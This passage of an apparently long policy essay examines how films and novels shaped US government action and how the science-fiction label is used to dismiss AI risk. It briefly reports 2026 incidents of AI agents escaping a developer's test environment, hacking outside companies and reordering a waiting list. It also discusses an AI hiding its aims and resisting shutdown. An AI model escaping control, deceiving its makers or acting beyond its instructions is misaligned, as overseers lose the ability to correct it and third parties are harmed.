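Members of Congress differ from paid volunteers in ways that could make a story affect them either more or less. Most of the British parliamentarians García Martínez met in 2025 knew little about AI. If they resembled the participants in *The As-If Machine*, a story could have changed their views more than it would change those of someone with firm opinions. But in the autumn of 2026, AI risk became a regular news story and politicians began to take public positions on it. In this respect AI is now more like science funding than satellites, so the same film would probably have less effect than it would have had two years ago.

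Staff probably weaken the effect too. People absorbed in a story are less likely to argue with it, but an adviser or a lobbyist can raise objections afterward. That protection depends on having an adviser who knows the subject, and few of those parliamentarians had one. An aide can also reinforce the story, especially if the aide has seen the film too.

The effects of party positions and repeated exposure are harder to judge. A volunteer in an experiment reads one text, but a senator hears warnings, rebuttals and campaign advice on AI in the same week, so any single story should matter less to the senator. On the other hand, years of similar films might have a cumulative effect that no experiment with one film could detect, and this is the effect Daniel and Musgrave have in mind.

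There is a little evidence about professionals. In her survey on autonomous weapons, Carpenter found that people with military connections were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Expertise evidently doesn't always reduce concern. The finding also suggests that these people had their own reasons for worrying, which a survey of their film habits would miss. Other research on political insiders has relied heavily on interviews and observation, though people are not always good judges of what influenced them. Carpenter used these methods to study campaigners against autonomous weapons in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*.

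These experiments also measure averages. An average shift of 0.16 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot, and a president might be one of the few. The experiments therefore can't rule out that a film changed one leader's mind, though they make it less likely in any given case.

Very little is known about how long the effects last. Ashkinaze and colleagues took their measurements straight after the task, and Green and Appel say only that stories change people "at least temporarily". An effect could fade within days, but it could also grow, as Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in a 2007 experiment that tested readers of a fictional story again after two weeks. One explanation is that people forget the source of a claim before they forget the claim. Green and Appel also describe people who keep thinking about a story, imagining other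 endings or discussing it with friends, which could prolong its influence.

Two weeks is still a short time in government, where an order or a bill can take months. Researchers studied a real broadcast when they surveyed viewers of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war.

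## How earlier films and novels led to government action

Historians can check two famous stories about Ronald Reagan and films much more closely than the one about President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*. They can read Reagan's diary and the log that aides kept of his movements, but Biden's White House papers are still closed. In a third story, Bill Clinton read a novel about germ warfare and asked whether it could come true. The evidence for this comes mainly from journalists who interviewed the people involved.

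### *WarGames* and the computer-security directive

In *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager looks for computer games by having his modem dial every number in an area. He gets into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and starts what he thinks is a game. The military has given this computer control of its missiles because human crews hesitated in a drill. The computer treats the game as real and nearly starts a nuclear war.

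Most accounts of what happened next go back to the journalist Fred Kaplan. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Reagan saw the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. The following Wednesday he met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards, described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of communications and computers.

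Vessey could answer quickly because his staff took the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying service. Latham knew the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and assumed both countries could eventually do the same to the United States.

The records support the first half of this story. The White House log, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), lists *War Games* under 4 June. According to the White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983), Vessey was on the list of participants for Wednesday's meeting and 16 members of Congress attended. But aides compiled these papers to plan the day and did not record what anyone said. Reagan's own *Diary Entry* (1983) for 8 June mentions the meeting and a visiting basketball team but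 not the film, though the entry is so short that the omission means little.

Lou Cannon, who covered Reagan for decades, wrote in a 1991 biography that Reagan told members of Congress the plot of *WarGames*. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, also remembers the president raising it with the members of Congress. So Reagan almost certainly talked about the film that week. The exchange with Vessey is less certain, because the evidence for it comes largely from Kaplan's research more than thirty years later.

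Other people besides Reagan asked whether the film's events could happen. Weinberg says that Nancy Reagan broke the silence at the end of the film by asking, "Could that really happen?" *Is this a game, or is it real?* cites the work of the historian Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organization asked officials much the same question. The Pentagon would have needed an answer that summer even if the president had not seen the film.

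The link from Vessey's answer to the directive is weaker. CIA files contain an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. On the sheet, a CIA officer described the work as a revision of President Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group, which first met on 29 August and started from an NSA draft. The officer did not mention the film or a question from the president.

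Officials were also rewriting related policy before Reagan could have prompted them. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive-97 (NSDD-97), National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983) is dated 13 June, nine days after the screening, and a directive normally takes much longer to write.

One detail on the routing sheet favours Kaplan. The officer noted that the new draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, and that this changed its scope significantly. Reagan had asked about computers, and the group first met twelve weeks after he saw the film. If *WarGames* changed anything in the directive, it was probably the addition of computers.

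There were other reasons to include computers, though. The signed text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), explained that new technology was erasing the distinction between telecommunications and computing. In the summer of 1983, the FBI tracked down the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One of them testified to Congress in September. A month later, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called for a comprehensive policy.

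The worry predated the film. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and roam around it. Ware led a Pentagon task force on the problem that reported in 1970, and in 1981 the Pentagon set up a computer security centre at the NSA. The documents in Warner (2015), *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government*, go back to 1965. Kaplan therefore overstates the neglect when he writes that these warnings "went unheeded for decades", but few people outside these circles had paid much attention until the film.

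Ware also advised the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who asked him whether a hacker could really reach a military computer by telephone. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a line open. Lasker, whose parents had often had the Reagans to dinner, later arranged the Camp David screening through Nancy Reagan's office. The selection effect is therefore weak here, because the president didn't choose the film out of concern about computers.

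The agencies took another year to agree on a text. CIA staff were still circulating drafts in February (CIA, 1984), and CIA reviewers objected that one version would weaken agency heads' power over their own budgets. Under a later, undated White House draft, a representative of the defence secretary would chair the new committee on computer security. The signed version instead made the assistant secretary for communications and intelligence the chair, a post Latham held.

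Kaplan also overstates the directive Reagan signed, writing in *Dark Territory*, his book on cyber war, that it put the NSA in charge of securing all computer networks in the United States. The directive made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of government systems that handled sensitive information, but officials were only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies. Even that alarmed Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who did not want a spy agency supervising civilian computers. He got Congress to pass a law, which Reagan signed in January 1988, that made a civilian agency responsible for securing unclassified government systems instead. The directive's committee issued a *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* in 1986, so MEL Magazine is wrong to say the committee was never formed.

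The film's influence on Congress is easier to see. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members showed clips in hearings and called it a realistic picture of the threat. Congress passed the first federal law against hacking in 1984 and a broader one, still in force, in 1986. But Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977, so here too the film helped an existing proposal.

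NSDD-145 left out the theme of *WarGames* most relevant to AI risk. The film is about a boy who breaks into a computer, but also about a military that has let a machine decide when to launch. General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, liked the second theme. According to Lasker, he complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the loop. Yet the directive covers only spying and unauthorized access. Latham and the NSA had expertise and a plan for dealing with hacking, so that part of the film became policy.

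### *The Day After* and arms control

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million Americans. It follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear war. Reagan had watched a tape at Camp David on 10 October, and in that day's *Diary Entry* (1983) he called it very effective and said it "left me greatly depressed". Because Reagan wrote the entry himself that day, it is far better evidence of an emotional effect than any available about Biden or Vance.

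Reagan also wrote in reaction that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, a view he had held for years. Gizmodo points out that he wrote about the film twice and argues that he thought it supported his tough policy towards Moscow. The second entry, from 18 November, fits this reading well. In it, Reagan dismissed the film as anti-nuclear propaganda and planned for his side to present it as a reason to continue its existing policy. George Shultz, the secretary of state, made that case on ABC straight after the broadcast.

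Some historians think the film mattered anyway. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that Reagan turned towards negotiation in January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and counted *The Day After* among several shocks from the previous autumn. Another was a Pentagon briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. Reagan called the briefing a most sobering experience and wrote in his memoirs that the events it described resembled those in the film. The film may therefore have prepared him to take the briefing seriously.

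This was not Reagan's first briefing on the nuclear plans, however. Officers had begun explaining them to him before his inauguration, and he received what amounted to an accelerated course in November 1981, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. In a 1982 exercise, he watched Soviet missiles destroy the country on a map. He also had a practical reason to talk to Moscow. Intelligence reports suggested that Soviet leaders had feared an American attack in 1983, and National Security Archive (2013) documents record him wondering whether "maybe they are scared of us". He wanted to discuss this with them face to face.

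Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles is weak evidence that the film influenced policy, because Reagan had already proposed eliminating them in 1981. His policy did not change in the days after the broadcast. West Germany's parliament voted on 22 November to accept new American missiles, the first arrived the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on these weapons.

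The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has since said it is a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in arms control, although the story is well known. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's nuclear policy, since Reagan had formed his views well before any screening at Camp David. Weinberg was a loyal aide and might be expected to protect Reagan from the charge that he took his ideas from Hollywood, but the diary supports his claim about policy, though it indicates that the film affected Reagan's mood.

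#### What happened to the audience

Both supporters and opponents of the film expected it to shift public opinion. Researchers had weeks of warning, which is rare for a media event, so they could question people before and after the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University did this through national telephone surveys and found hardly any change in opinion on nuclear policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also compared opinions before and after, and the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak studied viewers' reactions. In general, people thought and worried about nuclear war more than before, but their views on weapons and arms control changed much less than the press had predicted.

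This resembles the results for the vignettes in *The As-If Machine*, which made a risk feel closer but did little to change policy views. The broadcast is a better guide to how films work in ordinary life, but it was a less controlled test. Viewers chose to watch, and many people already feared nuclear war, which left less room for change. Publicity had also been running for weeks, so some of the effect may have come before the first interviews. Shultz and a panel of other prominent figures then began arguing about the film as soon as it finished.

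Surveys of this kind can also miss small changes. If researchers question 500 people before a broadcast and another 500 after it, a shift of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance. These studies are therefore good evidence that there was no large change in opinion, but they could have missed a shift of five points, which among 100 million viewers would be five million people.

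### *The Cobra Event* and biological terrorism

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a lone scientist releases an engineered virus in New York that makes its victims attack their own bodies. Clinton read it within months of its publication. In August 1998, William Broad and Judith Miller reported in the New York Times that the book had so alarmed him that he told intelligence officials to assess whether the story was credible.

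On 10 April 1998 Clinton and several Cabinet members met a group of outside scientists and specialists at the White House. The group included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had warned about germ weapons for decades, and the geneticist Craig Venter. Its members thought the danger was real and that genetic engineering could make it worse, and they urged the government to stockpile vaccines and antibiotics. Clinton announced a stockpile in a speech at the Naval Academy on 22 May and soon asked Congress for nearly $300 million more for biological defence.

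The presidential announcement came only six weeks after the meeting because much of the work was already under way. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and three months later Clinton signed a directive on terrorism that covered chemical and biological weapons. Congress voted in 1996 to train city emergency services for such attacks. United Nations inspectors had also exposed a large Iraqi germ weapons programme. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, was already pressing for more. The novel seems to have increased Clinton's personal interest in work that his staff were expanding anyway, and perhaps the budget for it.

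Critics objected more to how officials used the novel than to the novel itself. Jonathan Tucker and Amy Sands called mass-casualty bioterrorism "an unlikely threat" in the title of a 1999 article, after studying past cases and finding very few deaths. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists and still failed to kill anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin, while Preston's villain does something much harder on his own. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, complained for years that officials exaggerated the threat by focusing on what was conceivable and neglecting what terrorist groups could actually do. In 1999 the government's own auditors found that it was buying medicines without first soundly assessing which attacks were likely.

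Thomas Monath, one of the specialists at the April meeting, was an executive at OraVax, a vaccine company that could gain from a stockpile. This doesn't mean his advice was wrong, but a president who is alarmed by a novel and then consults people who could profit from the response is not getting an independent check.

Later events gave some support to both sides. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and officials were glad to have the stockpile. But the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army laboratory, and the bacterium was a known one that does not spread from person to person. Preparations based on Preston's plot would have been for a different kind of attack, although antibiotics were useful in the real one.

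### From a story to a directive

After Reagan watched *WarGames* and Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, each president asked experts whether the danger was real, and they confirmed that it was. Officials who already had a proposal then used the president's interest to advance it. The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern in 1984, in which specialists keep their favourite solutions ready and wait until politicians become interested in a problem those solutions fit.

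| Step | *WarGames* | *The Day After* | *The Cobra Event* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story raises a question | Probable; the exact words come from later accounts | No recorded question, but a strong feeling on a known date | Reported by journalists within months |
| Experts respond | Latham, through Vessey | Pentagon briefing, which nobody has shown to be a response to the film | Outside scientists at the White House |
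| Existing proposal | Revision of the 1977 directive | Shultz's efforts to reopen talks; the 1981 missile offer | Clarke's counter-terrorism plans |
| Where the link is weakest | From the answer to the directive | From the feeling to any decision | From the novel to the budget, given Tokyo and Iraq |

The second step is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Both presidents reportedly asked whether something could happen, and an honest expert will say yes to almost anything physically possible. It is more useful to ask how likely the event is, how it compares with other risks, and what would make it less of a risk. Latham and the scientists had good reasons for concern, but a leader who is told that something could happen tends to accept the advisers' answers to these other questions too, including their views on which agency should get the money.

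Officials can use the opening a film creates only if they already have a proposal, and they might well have got that proposal through without the film. This limits how much credit the film deserves. *WarGames* may have sped up the directive, widened it to cover computers or made the president more willing to sign it. It is much less likely to be the reason the United States had a computer-security policy at all.

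These cases are famous because government action followed, which makes films look more powerful than they are. Reagan's log for the same week also lists *Return of the Jedi* on 2 June 1983 and *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who have criminals murdered, on 3 June. Nobody claims that *The Star Chamber* led to a directive on the courts. Reagan watched films at Camp David on most weekends for eight years, and historians argue about the influence of only a few.

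A film can worry a government without changing its policy. *On the Beach* (1959), in which fallout from a nuclear war kills everyone on Earth, was an international event, and President Dwight Eisenhower's Cabinet discussed it. Officials were mainly concerned that it would help campaigners against nuclear weapons. They prepared answers to its claims, but American nuclear policy continued much as before.

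*The Terminator* opened in October 1984, less than six weeks after Reagan signed NSDD-145. It was a hit, and its 1991 sequel was the highest-earning film of its year, but the United States adopted no directive or law on AI escaping human control for decades. If Reagan had asked Vessey whether AI could really do that, Vessey would have had trouble finding anyone in the Pentagon who thought the problem was urgent, let alone an office with a draft directive for the president to sign.

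## How the science-fiction association is used to dismiss AI risk

By 2017 some members of Congress were prepared to answer questions about *The Terminator* by telling people to worry less about AI. That May, Maryland Democrat John Delaney and Texas Republican Pete Olson founded the Congressional AI Caucus, partly to teach colleagues that the technology was not evil. In *Lawmakers*, an NPR interview that October, Olson said that people of his generation hear "AI" and think of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which "is not the AI we know right now".

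Olson paraphrased the warning Elon Musk had given the governors in July as "AI can take over the whole world" and replied, "That won't happen." He reasoned that these machines become "sort of intelligent" by learning from what they do. This doesn't answer Musk, since a machine that learns from experience may learn things its makers never intended.

Delaney also mentioned the *Terminator* films, and imagined AI-guided drones killing 10,000 people in 30 seconds. But he thought people had time to prevent this. He expected "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" first, and he and Olson had a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on AI. Olson brought up films too but, unlike Delaney, denied the danger outright.

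Olson's answer is an example of substitution, in which a film replaces the actual warning and is much easier to refute. Fiction could also weaken a warning through embarrassment, if people keep a worry to themselves to avoid sounding like film fans, or through familiarity, since someone who has watched machines take over in dozens of films may struggle to feel that it could really happen. Substitution is the easiest to document because it happens in public.

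### Jay Obernolte's evil robots

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has made the same joke about robots for years. He knows far more about AI than most of his colleagues. He studied engineering and computer science at Caltech and began a doctorate in AI at UCLA, where he worked on language processing and computer vision. He left when *NFL '95*, a game he had programmed for the Sega Genesis, became a hit.

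Obernolte had often said that the biggest risk from AI was not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes", according to a Washington Post profile that the Press Herald ran in May 2023. He was more worried about data privacy, the market power of large technology companies and AI's ability to influence people's behaviour. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, published that same week, Obernolte (2023) traced the robots to science-fiction films, sensational news and "our own worst imaginations". He called the real risks "far more abstract, but still equally concerning".

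Obernolte repeated the point after House leaders chose him in 2024 to lead a bipartisan task force on AI. In The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that robots out of *The Terminator* are "not what keeps me up at night". He worried instead about AI that pieces together supposedly anonymous personal data and uses it to sway opinion, about disinformation, and about AI making people with bad intentions more productive. That November he said the average American, asked about the dangers of AI, would give "an answer out of a 'Terminator' movie", according to WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI*. He also used a film character to explain why a ban on deepfakes is hard to write, imagining an opponent publishing a picture of Darth Vader with an arm around him.

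Obernolte had reasons for his view that did not depend on films. He compared chatbots to parrots, which can produce impressive sentences without understanding them. He thought Congress could not write a good rule before it knew what the rule was meant to prevent. Ted Lieu, his co-chair on the task force, took a similar view in 2024. Obernolte also feared that heavy regulation would hurt small companies, which can't afford Apple's lawyers. He was right that laser eyes were not a sensible basis for a law, and the harms he listed were already happening in 2023.

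The parrot argument has aged badly. Whether or not the agents that broke into Hugging Face understood anything in Obernolte's sense, they got in.

The main problem with the line is that it offers only a choice between a silly film and data protection. It leaves out an AI with no body that deceives its makers and escapes their control, which is much closer to what Nick Bostrom had described in 2014. Obernolte did not say in these remarks that this was impossible, but someone who had heard only about the robots would not have known to consider it.

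CSIS's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation* notes that the task force published its report in December 2024. The report had chapters on subjects from intellectual property to agriculture, but none on losing control of AI. The film version of the danger may have made that subject easier to leave out, but the task force's two leaders also wanted to see a specific harm first, which could explain the omission too. Obernolte told WTOP that the 24 members were "highly engaged and educated", so he evidently didn't think they had got their ideas from *The Terminator*. He mostly attributed the film picture of AI to the public.

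*Obernolte* (Urbach, 2026) reports that he mentioned the robots again in February 2026, saying that the misuse of AI to spread falsehoods and undermine democracy was, taken together, "probably just as consequential as an army of evil robots". He was still talking about misuse by people, but he no longer ranked the robots last.

Five months later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk that he wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in President Biden's order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. The causes it lists include a model "evading the control of its developer or user". Companies would have to report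 any loss of control, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent danger.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, does not mention robots. In it, Obernolte says that the bill "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that an advanced AI had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The breakout came too late to have inspired the bill, since another sponsor, Scott Peters, described an earlier draft that researchers and advocates had helped improve.

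Obernolte also wanted a single national rule. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits, and Trahan's summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. In 2025 he had led an attempt in the House to block state AI laws for ten years, which failed in the Senate. A national rule replacing the state ones would need some provisions of its own, so the bill is not proof that he had come to fear rogue AI. In September 2026 it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

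Even so, after three years of joking about evil robots, he wrote a detailed bill on loss of control. He probably used the line mainly to rank risks for a general audience. It could have had more effect on people who knew nothing else about the subject and heard it from Congress's best-known AI expert.

### Embarrassment and familiarity

People who keep quiet out of embarrassment leave no record, so the evidence comes from people who spoke anyway. In a March 2026 opinion piece, a campaigner who had been warning about rogue AI for over a decade recalled that "the standard response was: science fiction" (Fortune, 2026). The campaigner then described the present as "a Terminator-style scenario", so the experience had evidently not put them off the comparison. This is one person's summary of many conversations, and it doesn't show whether fiction caused the disbelief or merely gave people a polite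 way to express it.

Some senators seem to expect listeners to dismiss AI risk as science fiction, so they address the objection themselves. Politicians don't usually do this when they speak about bank failures. At a hearing in July 2023, Richard Blumenthal said that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy". Bernie Sanders has said that AI taking charge of the world, a fear he associated with science fiction, is "not quite so outrageous a concept" as it once seemed.

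By the spring of 2026, members of Congress had less reason to feel awkward about discussing AI risk. At a House roundtable that April, the discussion turned "toward the existential" as each lawmaker aired anxieties, according to Rep. Dave Min's office. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI with moral scruples might stop American forces from killing someone, nearly the opposite of the threat in *The Terminator*. Other members may still have been embarrassed and said nothing.

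The argument from familiarity is the most speculative. After OpenAI's system broke out in July 2026, an article in Fortune (2026) began, "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us," and called the event "Skynet Day". Readers can quickly understand from the joke what kind of thing has happened, but it also puts a real attack on a company in the same category as entertainment. But the availability heuristic suggests that familiar examples should make an event seem more likely, so dozens of films could just as well have prepared people to believe the news.

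Rep. Ted Lieu, at least, took the breakout seriously. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, from his office and dated 6 August 2026, he says that the most advanced models "are already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies. His claim describes an incident and doesn't depend on whether the listener has seen *The Terminator*.

### The case for keeping fiction out of policy

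Several writers instead object that science fiction makes people too afraid. In Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that films and novels set the terms of the debate about robots before engineers had built any. The public has absorbed a century of gloomy stories because they sell better than cheerful ones. Thierer fears that this leads to precautionary regulation, which treats an invention as dangerous until someone proves it safe. He also fears that talented people will avoid a field the public has learned to hate, as he thinks they avoided nuclear physics.

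Thierer says he loves the films, and he thinks AI needs some rules, including for drones and driverless cars. His view of superintelligence relied on experts who considered it remote or impossible, and that view has dated quickly. He published the essay in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out.

He also gives little evidence that fiction has influenced any particular official. He says that extreme fears had already inspired precautionary controls in the European Union, but the EU's draft AI law at the time dealt mainly with ordinary uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Just after discussing Bostrom, he rejects "silly sci-fi plots, bombastic headlines and kooky academic writing" together as a basis for policy. Bostrom's argument has premises that a critic can attack, but grouping it with film plots lets the critic dismiss it without addressing them.

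An opinion piece on Fox News goes further and says that policymakers should not refer to fictional AI at all. Its main example is that President Biden signed his executive order "after" watching *Mission: Impossible*, although he had been worried about AI for months and his staff were already at work. It also says that Senator Blumenthal "equated fiction with fact" at the July 2023 hearing, when he had said that the danger was not fiction. His case suggests that explicitly denying the association gives little protection against the accusation.

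The piece observes that fiction rarely comes up in debates on tax or agriculture, but acknowledges that energy, defence and biotechnology may be exceptions. In those fields, officials have to plan for disasters that have rarely or never happened. People turn to stories when they have no history to draw on, as Daniel Drezner argued about AI.

Legal scholarship contains a more careful version of the argument. It starts from social science research suggesting that stories about murderous machines give audiences a negative view of AI, and concludes that legislators should allow for the influence of science fiction before they decide anything. Frightened legislators might otherwise impose a moratorium, which could be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, or a licensing system, which could protect large companies from competitors. These points about moratoria and licences would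 be worth making even if science fiction had no influence on legislators.

All of these critics assume that fiction alarms people, which is the opposite of the complaint that it makes the danger seem ridiculous. Films could frighten some voters and embarrass some senators, but it would be odd for the same films to make the same person both overestimate the danger and laugh at it. What little experimental evidence exists slightly favours alarm. In Young and Carpenter's study of autonomous weapons, reminding people of the films affected only the keenest fans, who became more opposed to the weapons.

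People can use the claim that fiction inflates fear of AI to dismiss that fear, on the grounds that a worry from a film needs no answer. This is a fair response to someone whose only reason for worrying is *The Matrix*, but not to Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the technology. A danger can also be real even if someone has made a film about it.

### The reply that the films are partly right

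The blogger skluug thinks people who worry about AI should stop insisting, as they usually do, that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*. In skluug's view, the film's premise matches the experts' essential concerns, that machines might become more capable than their makers and might have different goals. Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, though critics of the film tend to remember it as hating people. Listeners who are told to forget the film and then hear an account of AI wiping out humanity may reasonably feel confused or even misled.

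skluug is right about the motive. Skynet is a crude illustration of Bostrom's point about staying switched on. Anyone who rejects the film because real AI won't be spiteful has misremembered it.

The film is less like Bostrom's scenario in how people would discover the danger. Skynet reveals itself almost at once, whereas Bostrom's machine would hide its aims while it was weak. A viewer who trusts the film will expect a clear warning and might be reassured if none comes.

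The incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of the comparison. PBS describes agents as going rogue when they take actions that their instructions did not spell out. One agent removed somebody from a waiting list and moved its own user up a place. Others got into the systems of outside companies. As in *The Terminator*, these agents did things their makers had not wanted, with no sign of hatred. But they don't seem to have been defending themselves, as the film's AI was, and the waiting-list incident was far less dramatic than the film's plot.

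skluug also suspects that advocates deny the likeness mainly because they fear sounding silly. This is a guess about other people's motives, though it fits Blumenthal's choice of words. Whether admitting the likeness would win anyone over is a separate question. Vice President Vance, who said in September 2026 that terminators were not going to seize the nuclear weapons, might have welcomed an opponent who claimed that they would. But advocates had been disowning the film for years by then, and he brought it up anyway.

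The most honest answer to "Is it like *The Terminator*?" is probably to say which part of the comparison holds. Some experts do expect machines to kill everyone, and simply answering "no" hides this. But if the answer is just "yes", many people will picture metal skeletons with guns, and a sceptic can then refute that scenario.

### Looking for the effect in Congress

Senate hearings offer some evidence that films do not regularly lead legislators to dismiss the danger of AI, since such an influence ought to show when they discuss AI at length. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of a few lines each into themes, looking for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. Science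 fiction was not among the three dominant themes, which were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

The belief that AI is unstoppable did the most to rule out strong measures. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," said William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He took the danger seriously but still set aside the most drastic remedy, for reasons unrelated to film.

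This is weak evidence that the science-fiction association has no effect. Leach was studying the influence of industry and might have passed over a joke about robots. Blumenthal made his own remark about science fiction at one of these hearings, and it did not amount to a theme. Members may also be more dismissive in private than in front of witnesses and cameras.

In January 2026 a blogger ran a broader survey, using the AI model Claude to look up every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another model, GPT-4o, to score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. Neither party was obviously more likely to do so, although most of the members who worried about humanity as a whole were Democrats. Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members.

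Fear of ridicule might have kept those 151 people silent, but they may also just have been busy with other issues, and the survey doesn't show which. The scores are also rough, since the blogger checked only some of them by hand, and the data all predate the summer's hacking.

Judging by the survey, technical knowledge doesn't settle the matter. Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, was among the most worried members, and so was Lieu, who has a computer science degree. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's in machine learning, complained that many people in the industry call AGI far off or say that someone can always unplug it. He did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

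Better evidence would come from interviews with staff who had cut a warning about AI from a speech because it sounded like a film, but nobody seems to have published any.

The arguments of September 2026 at least show how some politicians dismissed AI risk once it was in the news. The sceptical senators asked who would profit from regulation. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, called the industry's fears of human extinction overstated. According to Roll Call, he said that companies could regulate themselves and that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. President Trump called the issue a "sick conspiracy". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with Trump that it was a hoax but still wanted the industry to write the first rules.

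Vance and Trump did joke about the film version of AI risk that month, referring to terminators and attacking robots. But both had long opposed heavy regulation on economic grounds and because of China, so their policy would probably have been the same if *The Terminator* had never come out.

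## What fiction gets wrong about AI and what reaches legislation

Films probably had little influence on whether Vance and Trump supported strict rules on AI, but they could still shape what other politicians try to prevent. A legislator who pictures a machine becoming conscious and turning on its makers might write a bill about conscious machines and overlook other dangers. Three proposals from members of the House of Representatives can be used to check this: one from Brad Sherman, one from Raja Krishnamoorthi, who played the *Matrix* clip, and one from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran.

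### What storytellers need from a machine

For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live forever but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope to stop working but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy every desire but fear that nobody will need other people. They hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines that provide it will rise up. Cave and Dihal argue that in each pair the hope turns into the fear when people lose control.

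When politicians bring up Skynet, they mean the fear of an AI uprising, which is only a small part of what fiction about AI covers. Musk and Amodei, who cite Iain M. Banks, draw on the hopeful side of the genre.

*"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, surveyed a representative sample of people in the UK about these eight ideas. When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. Only two of the ideas, an easier life and a longer life, excited people more than they worried them. The survey predates ChatGPT, so fewer people would probably answer "robots" today, and it doesn't show that films led anyone to give that answer. In a 2018 report for the Royal Society, Cave, Dihal and colleagues warned that exaggerated stories and too many humanoid machines could distort debate, funding and regulation. Their worry was reasonable, but they had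 not measured any such effect on a law.

Much of the distortion has an ordinary cause, which is that a film needs things an audience can see and follow.

| What drama favours | Why a storyteller wants it | What researchers who warn of loss of control claim |
|---|---|---|
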